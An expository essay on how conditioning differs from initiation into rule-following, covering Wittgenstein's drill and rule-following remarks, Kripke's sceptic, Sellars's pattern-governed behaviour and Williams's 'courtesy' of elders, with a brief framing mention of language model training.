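# Initiation and Conditioning in Wittgenstein, McDowell and Language Model Training

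## What it is to follow a rule, and what conditioning is

Conditioning changes what a creature does by pairing stimuli or by reward and punishment, and it works whether or not the creature understands why. Initiation brings a learner into a shared practice, such as counting or naming colours, as a participant who is held to its standards. Small children seem to learn language by methods that look much like conditioning, yet they grow up able to give reasons for what they say. Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951), an Austrian philosopher who taught at Cambridge, gave the problem of how this happens its modern form. John McDowell, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, gave one of its best-known answers. The same problem now arises for language models, the programs behind chatbots, because their ability to use language also comes from training.

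A pigeon in a box gets grain when it pecks at a disc lit red, and nothing when it pecks at the disc lit green. It soon pecks only at red. A mother holds up a red brick and says "red" to her child. She smiles when the child repeats the word, and shakes her head when the child says it of an orange. The corrections may be much alike, but people describe the results differently. If the pigeon pecks at an orange disc, nobody supposes that it has a false opinion about the disc. If the child calls the orange red a year later, she has not only departed from what her mother rewards but is wrong about what red is.

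### Two kinds of conditioning

Psychologists distinguish two basic forms of conditioning. In classical conditioning, as Noba's *Conditioning and Learning* defines it, an animal learns to associate a stimulus in its surroundings with a significant event, such as food. In operant (or instrumental) conditioning, it learns to associate its own behaviour with such an event. The usual example of classical conditioning is Ivan Pavlov's experiment, which *Learning and Unlearning of Pain* describes. Pavlov rang a bell whenever he fed a dog, and after some time the bell alone made the dog salivate. The food did not depend on anything the dog did. A dog that fetches a ball for praise, or stops digging in a flower bed because its owner punishes it, is learning by operant conditioning, as is the pigeon in the box.

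Either kind of learning can fade. If the bell keeps ringing without food, or pecking no longer brings a reward, the response gradually disappears, which psychologists call extinction. *Exploring the cognitive and motor functions of the basal ganglia* describes how, once the reward returns, an animal relearns the old behaviour much faster than it first learned it, so extinction evidently leaves some of the training in place.

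Generalisation matters more for what follows. An animal that has learned to respond to one stimulus also responds to similar ones, though less strongly the less similar they are. *Searching for nothing* cites an experiment in which pigeons got food for responding to a tone of 1000 hertz and none when the tone was absent. The birds then responded often to nearby frequencies and less and less often to more distant ones. Other experimenters found the same pattern with things the birds could see.

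The pigeon, like the child, goes on to new cases, since it will peck at shades of red it has never seen. So the difference between them can't be that the pigeon merely repeats what its trainer rewarded. The pigeon's rate of pecking falls as the color shifts from red toward orange, but no point on that curve marks where pecking stops being right. An experimenter can draw a line somewhere between red and orange and count the pecks beyond it as errors, but that line comes from the experimenter, not from the pigeon's responses.

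### Fitting a rule and following one

Behaviour fits a rule if it does not break it, which is a very weak condition. The pigeon's pecks fit the rule "peck at red", but they also fit "peck at anything that is not green" and "peck at whatever has been rewarded so far". Even a falling stone fits the law of falling bodies. Following a rule means acting as one does because the rule requires it, so someone who is following a rule and departs from it has made a mistake. If behaviour merely fitted the rule and then changes, nothing has gone wrong, because it now fits some other rule instead.

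In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines translating a game of chess, move by move, into yells and stamps of the feet. Two people yell and stamp in such a way that a suitable key would translate the noise back into a chess game. Under that key, their behaviour fits the rules of chess, but Wittgenstein asks what right anyone would have to say that they were playing a game. In a later case, a man seems to be guided by a rule, but the rule is missing. He moves one point of a pair of compasses along a line, which he treats as his rule, and draws with the other point. As he does so, he opens and closes the compasses with apparent care, watching the line as if it determined what he did. But an onlooker finds no regularity in the opening and closing and could not learn to do it from him. So neither behaving in a way that fits a rule nor seeming to be guided by one is enough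 for following a rule.

People who follow a rule can usually also say why they acted as they did. A reader who is asked why she reads a word aloud in a certain way points to the letters. That is a justification, and she does not need an experiment to find it, whereas people commonly use experiments to establish causes. In *Two Orders of Things*, Queloz (2017) collects Wittgenstein's arguments that reasons are not a species of cause, and notes that most philosophers of action now follow Donald Davidson in holding that they are. The difference between the pigeon and the child does not depend on which view is right. Even if every reason is a cause, many causes are not reasons, and the grain could be one of those.

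### The pupil who adds 2

Wittgenstein's main example is a lesson in arithmetic. A pupil has learned to write down the natural numbers. His teacher then teaches him to write other series in response to orders of the form "+ n", so that at "+ 2" he writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. They do exercises and tests with numbers up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue the "+ 2" series past 1000, the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012.

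The teacher tells the pupil to look at what he is doing. The pupil does not understand. He thought this was how he was meant to do it, and he points at the series and says he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples is no use, because he accepts all of them. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil naturally responds to the order as other people would respond to an order to add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, and 6 up to 3000.

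The pupil's answers agree with everything he was shown, so they don't show that he is stupid. We can write the teacher's rule as "from any number *x*, go to *x* + 2", and the pupil's as "from *x*, go to *x* + 2 if *x* is below 1000, to *x* + 4 if *x* is at least 1000 and below 2000, and so on". Starting from 0, the two rules give the same first 501 numbers. More exercises would not have settled which rule he was following, because for any number at which the lessons stop, there is a rule that changes just after it. The same problem arises with rules that have no sudden break. If *k* counts the places in the series, starting from 0, the formula 2*k* + *c* × *k*(*k* − 1)(*k* − 2)(*k* − 3) gives 0, 2, 4, 6 for any number *c*, because the second part is zero in the first four places. The next number is 8 if *c* is 0, and 32 if *c* is 1. Every teacher can offer only a finite list of examples,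 and every such list fits infinitely many rules.

The natural reply is that 1002 is right because the teacher *meant* it to come after 1000. Wittgenstein grants that she meant it, and asks what meaning it consisted in. She did not think of that step at the time, or of endlessly many others, such as the step from 1866 to 1868. Perhaps she meant that the pupil should always write the next number but one, and all the steps follow from that. But she and the pupil disagree about exactly what follows from that sentence at 1000. She can truly say that she would have answered "1002" if asked. Wittgenstein compares this with saying that one would have jumped in after a man if he had fallen into the water. It is a fact about what she would have done, and it does not yet explain why the pupil ought to do the same.

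### Why an interpretation does not help

Perhaps the pupil needs an interpretation of the order. The teacher therefore explains that "+ 2" means "write the next number but one". The pupil agrees, and after 1000 he writes 1004, because he takes "next but one" as others would take "next but one up to 1000, then next but three". She explains "next but one", and he does the same with her explanation. Each explanation consists of more signs, and the signs need applying just as the first ones did. In Wittgenstein's image an interpretation hangs in the air together with what it interprets and cannot hold it up. It does not help to move the interpretation into the teacher's head, since a formula before her mind is a sign too. Bianchin (2012), in *Bildung, Meaning, and Reasons*, makes the same point with a colour word. A speaker calls a red box "red" one day, and an orange box "red" on another, foggy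 day. If her word meant "red, or orange on a foggy day", she was right both times. She cannot exclude that reading by appeal to what she intended, because her intention has a content, and the question comes up again for that. (Wilfrid Sellars, an American philosopher, found a related regress in the idea that people learn a language by first grasping its rules.)

If some interpretation makes 1004 accord with the order, another makes it conflict with the order, and the same goes for 1002. Then nothing either accords or conflicts with a rule, so neither the pupil nor his teacher is right or mistaken. Wittgenstein states this paradox in section 201.

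In the next paragraph, Wittgenstein calls this a misunderstanding and traces it to the habit of putting one interpretation behind another, as if each would satisfy us until we thought of the next. He writes that the regress shows there is "a way of grasping a rule which is *not* an interpretation", which people display, from case to case, in what they call following the rule and going against it. McDowell's reading of Wittgenstein depends on this sentence. The argument is a reductio. If grasping a rule always consisted in interpreting it, there would be no such thing as getting a rule right or wrong. But there is, so grasping a rule does not always consist in interpreting it.

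Wittgenstein wants to keep the word "interpretation" for replacing one expression of a rule by another. A walker who sees a signpost pointing right and turns right has normally replaced nothing. If she later notices that she has taken the left-hand path, she turns back, and if her companion hesitates, she tells him which way to go. Her understanding of the signpost lies in being able to do these things. She might have to interpret the sign if someone had knocked the post askew, but the fact that doubt is possible in some circumstances doesn't mean that she had a doubt here and settled it. If someone keeps asking her why she goes the way the arm points, she will soon run out of answers. Wittgenstein says that at this point he has reached bedrock, and is inclined to say that this is simply what he does.

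### Kripke's sceptic

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke turned the pupil's case into a general doubt about meaning. Claudine Verheggen sets out the argument in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*. Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and now answers "125" to "68 + 57". A sceptic asks how she knows that by "+" she used to mean *plus*, and not *quus*, a function which gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. The sceptic demands a fact about her that makes it true that she meant plus and also shows that she is justified in answering "125". Kripke argues that there is no such fact. In his "sceptical solution", he stops looking for one and asks instead when people may properly *say* that someone means plus. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's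 Wittgenstein*, they may do so when they see that her use agrees with theirs in enough cases.

Verheggen reports that almost all the first commentators rejected this as a reading of Wittgenstein, since he meant to dissolve the paradox and Kripke treats it as a real problem that needs a solution. Philosophers still discuss the problem, whether or not it is Wittgenstein's, and one part of it bears directly on conditioning. The obvious candidate for the missing fact is a disposition, which is just what conditioning produces. On this view, she means plus because she would have answered "125". Kripke objects that a person's dispositions are finite while the addition table is not. He also objects that people are disposed to make mistakes, so if the disposition fixed the meaning, her regular slips would count as correct answers to some other sum. Philosophers still defend more elaborate versions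 of the dispositional answer. If one of them succeeds, the pigeon and the child differ much less than they seem to.

### Practices, reasons and second nature

The idea of bedrock makes the walker seem like the pigeon again, since the pigeon also simply does what it does. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines a critic objecting that the walker's training to react to signposts explains only what causes her to turn right, not what following the sign consists in. He replies that he has said more than this, because a person goes by a signpost only where there is an established use of signposts, a custom. He also denies that there could have been only one occasion on which only one person followed a rule. He calls following a rule a practice, since otherwise thinking one was following it would be the same as following it.

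A practice is a shared and lasting way of doing something in which performances count as correct or incorrect. Chess is an example. When two people say "let's play chess", the list of rules, the teaching of the game and the daily playing of it connect their words with all the moves they have not yet thought of. Whether this answers the critic depends on what "custom" means. An experimenter could condition a thousand pigeons to peck at red, but their pecking would not be a practice, because the fact that they all do the same thing does not explain what would make a peck correct.

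Many philosophers now use Sellars's phrase "space of reasons" for what is missing. Sellars held that when we say someone knows something, we place her in this space, where one claim justifies another and a speaker can defend what she says, rather than only describing her condition. The child who has learned "red" will in time understand that what is red all over is not green, and will take back the word when someone shows her that the lamp lighting the object was tinted.

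McDowell adds the idea of second nature. A creature's second nature consists of the capacities and tendencies that it acquires through upbringing and that have become its natural way of living, whereas its first nature consists of those it has without upbringing. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who held that good habits formed early grow into practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation calls for. Bianchin reads McDowell as modelling second nature on this account. Hegel applied the phrase "second nature" to habit, which he called "nature" because it has become immediate and "second" because the soul has produced that immediacy in itself.

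### The puzzle

A teacher can give a reason only to someone who can already take something as a reason. A beginner cannot do this yet, or even ask what a thing is called. So the teaching has to start with showing, repeating, encouraging and discouraging, which also work on dogs and pigeons. Wittgenstein accepted this consequence. *Bring Me an Apple!* (Valeri, 2025) quotes his remark that any explanation has its foundation in training. But these methods produce ways of responding, and any way of responding fits many rules. It is unclear how adding more ways of responding could produce someone who follows a rule.

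One could reject the puzzle by saying that the child had reasons from the start and lacked only the words. But then she would be like a foreigner who already has a language, and we would still have to explain how anyone comes to have reasons. One could instead say that the adult is only conditioned, as a pigeon is, though in much more complicated ways, and that "wrong about red" means only "likely to displease other speakers". That is consistent, but it gives up the distinction between being wrong and being unpopular, which hardly anyone can do without for long.

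Four accounts are meant to improve on this. Wittgenstein treats the first steps in language as drill (his word, *Abrichtung*, is the ordinary German for training animals) and relies on the child's natural reactions and the customs around her for the rest. On a second account, descended from Sellars, a learner's responses become moves in the space of reasons when people already in it treat her as answerable for them. McDowell holds that a normal human upbringing opens the child's eyes to reasons that were there all along, and that there is no further gap to explain. On the fourth account, the child's training was perhaps never quite the same as the pigeon's, because of what she brings to it, above all her readiness to attend to things together with another person.

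## Wittgenstein on training as drill

Readers have to piece together Wittgenstein's view of how children learn to speak from short remarks, and the bluntest is also one of the earliest. In the *Brown Book*, a set of notes he dictated in English in the 1930s, he imagines a society whose whole language consists of a builder calling out "brick" or "slab" and his man bringing a stone of that shape. Adults train their children to use this language by example, reward, punishment and the like. Wittgenstein says he means "trained" in a way "strictly analogous" to the way people talk of training an animal.

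In part of the training, an adult points to a stone, draws the child's attention to it and says the word. At first the child only repeats the word, and later she says it when the adult points. Much of this would also work with a parrot. But the teacher sets an example and relies on the child to copy it, whereas nobody showed the pigeon in the box how to peck.

The builder and his man return at the opening of *Philosophical Investigations*, this time in German. In section 5 Wittgenstein says that children are taught to talk by drill (*Abrichten*), not by explanation. In section 6 he calls the teacher's pointing "ostensive teaching" ("ostensive" means done by pointing) rather than definition, because the child cannot yet ask what anything is called. He grants that this teaching associates the word with the thing, but he doubts that the association amounts to understanding. A picture of a slab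 might come into the child's mind whenever she hears "slab", but the builder uses the word to get a slab, not to call up a picture.

The same pointing, with different instruction around it, would have produced a quite different understanding. In an example from Wittgenstein's earlier notes, an adult may teach the word "three" by pointing at slabs, exactly as he does to teach "slab". The difference is that the learner of "three" then has to recite the numerals up to three and pick up one slab for each. In the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein compares the pointing to a lever joined to a rod. It is a brake lever only if the rest of the mechanism is there, and on its own it isn't even a lever.

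In section 206, Wittgenstein extends drill from words to rules. He says following a rule is like obeying an order, in that people train us to do it and we react in a particular way. He then asks who is right if two people react differently to the same order and training. He doesn't say which, but imagines an explorer who has to decide whether people whose language she does not know are giving and obeying orders. She can only go by the ways of acting that human beings share. So a reaction is not correct merely because training produced it.

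Wittgenstein gives his fullest description of a lesson in section 208. The pupil lacks the concepts "same" and "regular", so the teacher cannot define them for him. Instead the teacher shows him things of the same colour, length or shape, and makes him find others. He starts an ornamental pattern and has the pupil continue it. He expresses agreement, rejection, expectation or encouragement, sometimes letting the pupil go his own way and sometimes holding him back. Wittgenstein describes this with the ordinary German words for exercise and instruction, not with *Abrichtung*. He insists that the teacher is not withholding deeper knowledge for the pupil to guess. He also distinguishes teaching meant to cover only the examples from teaching that "points beyond" them, for which a gesture meaning "go on like this" may be enough. The pigeon also goes beyond its examples, but its trainer never told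 it to go on, and it is hard to see how he could have.

### Augustine's child

The *Investigations* opens with a passage in which Augustine recalls how he learned to speak. He noticed that adults made a sound and turned towards an object, and he gathered from their faces and gestures that they meant to point it out. He gradually worked out what the words stood for, and then used them to express his wishes. Valeri observes that the adults in this story take no great interest in the child, who does all the perceiving and guessing himself. Wittgenstein comments in section 32 that Augustine describes the child as if he had come to a foreign country and already had a language, only not this one, or as if he could already think, only not yet speak.

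Explanation by pointing works well enough for a traveller, but he can still misunderstand. If someone points at two nuts and says "two", he may take the word as the name of that group of nuts, just as he may take a person's name for the name of a colour or a point of the compass. His host can prevent the mistake by saying "this *number* is called two", but then the traveller has to understand "number". If the host explains that in other words, the traveller has to understand those too. Wittgenstein says there is still a last explanation, just as a road has a last house even though somebody could always build another.

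The learner must already have a place for the new word. Telling someone "this is the king" teaches him how to use the chess piece only if he knows the rest of the game, or has at least played or watched other games. Simpson (2013), in *Wittgenstein & Stage-Setting*, lists what a child would need to know to learn "cat" from a definition of this kind. She would have to know whether the adult was pointing at an object or a number, what sort of object it was, and that pointing while speaking is a way of giving a name.

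So every explanation uses abilities that the learner already has. If those abilities always came from earlier explanations, nobody could ever have started learning. This is the point of Wittgenstein's remark in *Zettel*, a collection of fragments he kept in a box, that any explanation has its foundation in training. But the argument shows only that the first abilities do not come from explanation, and they might be inborn. In *Coming to Language*, Moyal-Sharrock recounts how the American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that they are. Fodor held that nobody can learn a language without already having one, and concluded that children are born with a language of thought, to which they match the words they hear. This is Augustine's picture, supported by a theory of the mind. Moyal-Sharrock replies that a child needs only a language *around* them, human reactions of their own, and somebody to train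 them. Her reply is a good one if training can give a first language to a child who has none, which Fodor thought impossible.

### The first word a pupil reads

If drill comes first and understanding later, it is natural to look for the moment when one gave way to the other. Wittgenstein considers such a moment in his discussion of reading, by which he means here only saying aloud what is on the page. He imagines people who train human beings, or other creatures, to serve as reading machines. An untrained pupil sees a written word and makes a noise that happens to be roughly right. A bystander says that he is reading, but the teacher says it was an accident. The pupil keeps getting words right, and after a while the teacher says "Now he can read!" Wittgenstein asks whether she was wrong about the early word, and which word was the first the pupil read.

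Wittgenstein says it makes no sense to ask which word a pupil read first, unless we adopt a convention, such as that the first word a person reads is the first of the first fifty in a row that he gets right. Suppose a pupil gets words 6 to 20 right, gets word 21 wrong, and never makes a mistake again. He began to read at word 22 if the convention requires fifty in a row, but at word 6 if it requires ten, and nothing about the pupil gives us a reason to choose one number over the other.

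In other cases there would be a first word. If reading were a special feeling, it would be the word at which the pupil first had that feeling. A machine built like a pianola (a piano that plays itself from a roll of paper) could be said to read only after certain wires had joined certain parts. But for the living pupil, "reading" meant reacting to written signs in certain ways, and the change was in his behaviour over a stretch of words.

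An objector will say that we know too little about the brain, and that if we could look inside, we would see the reading connection form. Wittgenstein asks how the objector can be so sure that there is such a connection. If he thinks there *must* be one, before anyone has looked, he is holding on to a way of picturing the matter that he finds attractive, not reporting anything about brains. Researchers might find a connection, but only the way pupils who had it went on to read could justify calling it the connection for reading.

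The passage makes the puzzle about drill somewhat less pressing. If learning to follow rules is like learning to read in this respect, no single trained response has to turn a conditioned creature into someone who follows a rule. The same noise can be an accident in one pupil and reading in another, depending on what comes before and after it, and a child may come to follow rules without there being a first time she did so. But the lack of a sharp boundary does not explain how following a rule differs from merely responding as conditioned. The living reading machine only reacts to signs, so Wittgenstein cannot have meant its training as a complete model of how a child comes to follow rules.

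### The dispute over *Abrichtung*

English readers met a milder word, because Elizabeth Anscombe, Wittgenstein's student and translator, translated *Abrichtung* as "training", as he had done himself in English. Friesen (2017), in *Lost in Translation*, cites two dictionaries. The standard German one defines the word as training an animal, especially a dog, for particular actions. A German-English one adds breaking in a horse and planing a piece of wood until it is true. According to a University of Warwick teaching handout, the word is used for whipping horses and never of children, and it is an enduring puzzle that Wittgenstein thought it relevant to language.

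Huemer (2006), in *The transition from causes to norms*, takes the word *Abrichtung* literally. He reads Wittgenstein as sharply distinguishing teaching from training. Adults condition newborn children to react in specific ways to specific stimuli, which then allows the children to acquire concepts and follow rules. A lecture from the early 1930s, which Friesen quotes, supports Huemer. In it Wittgenstein divides training into two steps. The trainer does certain things, and the subject reacts, with the possibility of improvement. He says that a description of training can leave out understanding and still be complete. This account of training is very close to a definition of conditioning. The philosopher Michael Luntley also takes *Abrichtung* to mean conditioning, but he considers conditioning insufficient as a basis for language and doubts that Wittgenstein thought it was sufficient.

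Friesen thinks the word *Abrichtung* suggests something worse than conditioning, the breaking of an animal's will. He points out that Wittgenstein could have chosen *Ausbildung* or *Einarbeitung*, which suggest apprenticeship. He also recalls that Wittgenstein taught school in Austrian villages from 1920 to 1926. Wittgenstein regularly pulled his pupils' hair and boxed their ears, sometimes until they bled. In 1926 he hit an eleven-year-old boy on the head so hard that the boy fell unconscious. Wittgenstein walked out, left the village and gave up schoolteaching. A district court held hearings but dropped the case, perhaps because Wittgenstein's family was rich. Friesen does not think Wittgenstein was recommending any of this. He reads Wittgenstein as close to Freud and as a tragic philosopher of education, who held that children become human through conditioning that is itself inhuman.

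The brutality is well documented, but it is weak evidence about the meaning of *Abrichtung*, which Wittgenstein himself explained as example, reward and punishment. *Wittgenstein on training* (2018), a reply to Friesen, compares the later German texts with their translations and concludes that he used the word in his own way, for a variety of activities. Bowell (2017), in *Wittgenstein on teaching and learning the rules*, also attends to the subtle differences among his German words for teaching. In section 27 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein says that adults bring us up, *train* us, to ask what things are called, and he puts the ordinary verb for raising children right beside *abrichten*. *Abrichten* is unlikely to mean breaking a child's will here, since that would be an odd way to get her to ask questions.

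Friesen also supposes that the child's nature is opposed to rules, so adults have to force them on her. In Wittgenstein's example of pain, however, training extends something the child already does. A child hurts himself and cries, and adults teach him exclamations and later sentences, which replace the crying. Moyal-Sharrock stresses that these words do not describe the cry but express pain as the cry did.

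Friesen's opponents also face a difficulty. Friesen quotes the philosopher Christopher Winch, who distinguishes human training from conditioning on the ground that human training always involves language and rule-following. That may be true of teaching someone to drive, but training that already involves following rules cannot explain how a beginner came to follow her first rule.

Others hold that the whole quarrel rests on a mistake about the kind of remark Wittgenstein was making. In a short early version of *Lost in Translation*, Friesen lists Hans-Johann Glock among those who take the remarks on training to be conceptual. They can appeal to section 412 of *Zettel*, where Wittgenstein asks whether he is doing child psychology and answers that he is connecting the concept of teaching with the concept of meaning. On this view, he was reminding philosophers that one person can teach another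 what a word means by examples and practice, with no further ingredient that the teacher has and cannot pass on. How gentle the training is then hardly matters, because he was not making claims about which methods work with young children.

This is probably right about his purpose, but the remarks still depend on facts about children. Glock himself, whom Valeri quotes, says that training presupposes patterns of reaction, though not understanding. For example, a child looks where someone points, whereas a cat looks at the finger. Wittgenstein says in section 6 that pointing belongs to the training because human beings happen to be like that, and that one could imagine it otherwise.

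### What drill leaves out

Valeri argues that drill is the foundation of learning, but only the foundation. To begin with, drill depends on the learner's nature, both as a member of a species and as an individual. Nobody can train a magpie as one trains a horse, or teach a dog to fetch if it runs the opposite way whenever someone throws a stick. It may be just as impossible to teach addition to a child who calmly insists that 2 + 2 is 7. Wittgenstein compares the pupil who writes 1004 after 1000 to a person who naturally responds to a pointing hand by looking from fingertip to wrist. Training can work on reactions like these, but the learner must have some reactions before it starts.

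Valeri also considers what happens after training has succeeded. Adults have taught a woman to call red things red, but one day people start to call a jacket green that she would call red, and more and more of them do so. Her training doesn't cover this case, so she has to judge whether they are making fun of her, somebody's eyes are diseased, or these people no longer speak her language. In his lectures on aesthetics Wittgenstein spoke of a "feeling for the rules", and in the *Investigations* he noted that people sometimes change the rules of a game while they play it. He also described an art expert who can see that a picture is not by a certain master. Others could have taught the expert this, but not in the way they taught him to calculate, because he had to look at and compare a great many pictures.

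This is a fair picture of mastery, but it helps less with the puzzle about beginners, because someone who can sense when a rule needs changing has been following it for some time. Moyal-Sharrock argues that drill is not enough even near the start, because the child must also acquire a normative attitude. She must come to treat ways of speaking and acting as right or wrong, and so learn to correct herself. Moyal-Sharrock cites Wittgenstein's remark that we not only give children practice in calculating but also train them to take a particular attitude towards a mistake. A child who has written 7 + 5 = 11 learns to cross it out, find where she went wrong and do it again, whereas a pigeon that no longer pecks at green does not regard its earlier pecks as mistakes.

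Yet Wittgenstein says that children get this attitude by training too. A sceptic can reply that crossing out a sum is just another response that adults reward, and that an experimenter could teach a pigeon to peck a key marked "error". We still need to explain what the attitude adds to the response.

### Drill as an origin

In its strongest form, Wittgenstein's view is that drill comes first, and that what develops from it can be rule-following even if the drill was only drill. Stickney (2017), in *Wittgenstein as educator*, describes this as mastering a technique. Mastery calls for ease and independence within the rules, which nobody can explain in causal terms alone, and its origin in training does not diminish it. For example, a woman whose parents got her to learn her multiplication tables by giving her sweets does not, at forty, multiply for sweets. It would be a mistake to infer that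 her arithmetic is still a conditioned response because it began as one.

In Valeri's example, someone asks a man for an apple and he brings it. Asked why, he says "because you told me to bring one", not "because I was trained to". Both statements may be true. His training explains how he became able to act on such a request, but he did not consult it, and it was not his reason. Training would equally explain why a well-trained dog might have brought the apple, but the dog could not give the request as its reason.

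Still, this shows only that drill is no obstacle. Ten thousand hours of drill will not get a dog to give the second answer, so anyone who holds that drill comes first has to explain what else contributed in the man's case. Wittgenstein never says how much of it was the man's natural reactions and how much was the customs of the people who taught him.

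## The view that a community gives the learner standing

Drilling a child may become initiation because the adults who do it already follow the rules. A mother who teaches her child "red" wants a certain performance, as a man does when he teaches a dog to fetch, but she also knows what would count as a mistake, and she answers the child's noises as if they were remarks. Wilfrid Sellars gave the first detailed account of how much a trainer's knowledge can help a learner who does not yet share it.

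### Learning a language without obeying its rules

In "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954), Sellars argues that learning a language cannot be learning to obey its rules. Take the rule "say 'red' when someone shows you a red thing and asks its colour". To obey it, and not merely behave in a way that happens to fit it, a child would have to understand it. But the rule is a sentence about a word, so she would need a language for talking about words before she had learned any words. That language would have rules too, and to learn to obey those she would need a further language, and so on without end. This regress arises before the learner has any formula to interpret, unlike Wittgenstein's regress of interpretations, which arises for a pupil who already has one in front of him.

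Conforming to the rules is too weak a requirement for the child. In an early essay, *Language, Rules and Behavior*, Sellars imagines training an animal to sit up whenever he snaps his fingers, and a child who merely conformed would be no more advanced than that animal. By 1954 he wanted something between conforming to rules and obeying them.

Sellars's example is the dance of the bees. A scout bee returns from a patch of clover and makes a series of turns and wiggles that guide other bees to the food. The bee has no plan of the dance and follows no rule that calls for a particular move. But colonies whose scouts danced this way found more food and left more descendants, so the usefulness of the whole dance helps to explain why this bee makes each move. Sellars calls such behaviour pattern-governed. His later paper *Meaning as Functional Classification* (1974) defines this as behaviour that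 shows a pattern because the tendency to conform to it has been selectively reinforced and the tendency not to conform has been extinguished, and not because anyone who behaves this way intends the pattern. *Sellars on Functionalism and Normativity* (Akagi 2009) contrasts the bee with a falling body, which accelerates regularly but whose fall is not pattern-governed, because neither nature nor any person selected the body for accelerating that way.

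Parents can do for a child what natural selection did for the bees, and they can do it on purpose.

### What ought to be and what someone ought to do

Sellars's account of how parents do this depends on a distinction between two sorts of rule. Some rules are about what a person ought to do, such as "If you have made a promise, you ought to keep it." Others are about how things ought to be, such as "Clocks ought to strike on the quarter hour." A clock that strikes at ten past is not as it ought to be, but it has not failed in a duty, because clocks cannot act on requirements. Sellars thinks that some rules about people are of this second sort. People ought to feel sorrow for someone who is bereaved, for example, but nobody can simply decide to feel it. Rules about how things ought to be still imply that agents ought to do certain things. If clocks ought to strike on the quarter hour, whoever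 looks after a clock ought to oil it and set it right.

Sellars holds that the most basic rules of a language are rules about how things ought to be. He argues that seeing that something is red, like taking there to be a burglar in the next room, is not an action. Someone can decide to check the room for a burglar, but can't decide to take there to be one. If "This is red" is a response of this kind, a beginner can get it right or wrong without obeying a rule. Her trainers are the ones who obey rules, reasoning that children ought to respond to red things with "red", that praise and correction are likely to bring this about, and that they therefore ought to praise and correct.

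Suppose a father is teaching his daughter the word "red". At first she only makes the sound when he holds up a red brick. He gets her to make it for a red sock too, and to stop making it for an orange, so that her responses to things become what they ought to be. He also cares about which sentences she combines. If she says that the sock is red, she should be ready to say that it is coloured, and she should not add that it is green all over. Sellars thinks that the combinations a speaker avoids matter much more than the ones she produces. The father also wants the word to connect with her actions, so that when she says "I'll take the red one" she reaches for the red one. Until her "red" works in all these ways, Sellars says, we are classifying a sound, and we call it a word only "by courtesy and anticipation".

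So far the father has been thinking about both socks and the word "red", while his daughter has been thinking at most about socks. Later she thinks about the word as well. She tells her little brother that an orange isn't red, and she stops in the middle of a sentence to take back "red" and say "pink". She now trains both others and herself. Sellars adds that she may eventually devise new standards and reshape the language with them. He thinks that she gropes in all these directions at once and that her abilities develop together at each stage, rather than that she learns to talk about things first and about words only afterwards. This fits Wittgenstein's refusal to say which word a pupil read first.

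A learner's own remarks do not become acts of obedience when she becomes a trainer. In an example from Sellars, Jones says, "All men are mortal, so no non-mortals are men." Smith says that if he is entitled to "All men are mortal" he is also entitled to "No non-mortals are men", and then states both. The two men have uttered the same two sentences, but only Jones has inferred one from the other, while Smith has reasoned about what he may say. If every inference required reasoning like Smith's, the regress would arise again for adults.

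This deals with the regress, because a learner can now acquire a language before she understands its rules.

It is less clear that the account separates the child from the pigeon. The experimenter also had a pattern in mind and reinforced whatever fitted it. "This pigeon ought to peck at red and not at green" is a rule about how things ought to be. The experimenter is the one who obeys it, and the pecking counts as pattern-governed under Sellars's definition. So a trainer's grasp of a rule cannot by itself make training into initiation. The difference must lie in what the child acquires. Her word "red" supports some sentences and excludes others, whereas the pigeon's peck leads only to grain. She also comes to hold the rule herself.

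Gauker (2025) complains that Sellars never makes clear what the moves in a language are and gives no basis for evaluating them. This complaint matters most for the last step, from conforming to a rule to grasping it. Sellars describes this step as things falling into place. That describes well how the step looks, but it doesn't explain why children make it and pigeons don't. His account also needs a first generation of trainers, whom nobody could have trained. In "Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man" (1962), he accepted that conceptual thinking must have arisen as a whole, in a jump.

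### Speaking by courtesy

Meredith Williams, an American philosopher who has written at length on learning in Wittgenstein, writes in a 1994 article quoted by Simpson that a beginner makes judgements and requests "only by virtue of a courtesy extended to the learner" by people who have mastered the practice. On this account, adults produce the right responses in the child and also give those responses a status that the child could not give them.

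Stanley Cavell, another American reader of Wittgenstein, describes a case of this, which Bax retells in *Guiding or drilling?*. A father points to a cat and says "kitty", and his daughter points and says something similar, which may have sounded more like "kiddy". He smiles, hugs her and accepts the sound as what he had said. A week later she strokes a piece of fur and says "kitty" again. Cavell thinks that the father should not be disappointed, because without such leaps "she would never have walked into speech". An experimenter who wanted "kitty" for cats only would have recorded an error and withheld the reward, but the father treats the sound as an attempt to say something about the fur, and his reply helps her continue.

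*Peters and Initiation/ Williams and the ‘courtesy’ of elders* (2016), a set of University of Warwick lecture notes, sets out the difficulty that leads Williams to appeal to the courtesy. A beginner cannot yet learn from definitions by pointing, so her first training must rely on simpler abilities, which Williams takes to be the ones that conditioning works on. But exercising those abilities should produce only more conditioned responses. Williams answers that the child's surroundings supply what the child lacks. When a child says "milk", she may not yet be able to ask for milk as opposed to remarking on it. The word serves as a request if her mother says "You want some?" and fetches the jug, and as a remark if her mother says "Yes, that's milk".

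The Warwick lecturer takes Williams to mean that having a speaker's abilities is simply being treated by other speakers as having them, and finds this very odd. Williams's passage about courtesy does not commit her to that much, since it concerns only beginners. Simpson also quotes her as holding that standards must be part of regular, lasting ways of behaving and must not depend on any individual's say-so. On the milder reading, however, courtesy covers only the time before the child has mastered the practice. Sellars used the same word for that period, and meant that the child was not yet properly saying anything. Williams still has to explain how the child stops needing the courtesy.

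### Training that aims at a practice

José Medina, who builds on Williams, tries to close this gap by arguing that the child's training is normative from the start and never mere conditioning. Stickney, in *Wittgenstein’s Relevance to Philosophy of Education*, takes from Medina's *The Unity of Wittgenstein's Philosophy* (2002) the idea that only other skilled performers can recognise when a novice has mastered a technique. Wittgenstein's example is hearing that someone plays the piano with expression and not mechanically. He thought that explaining this would require explaining a whole culture.

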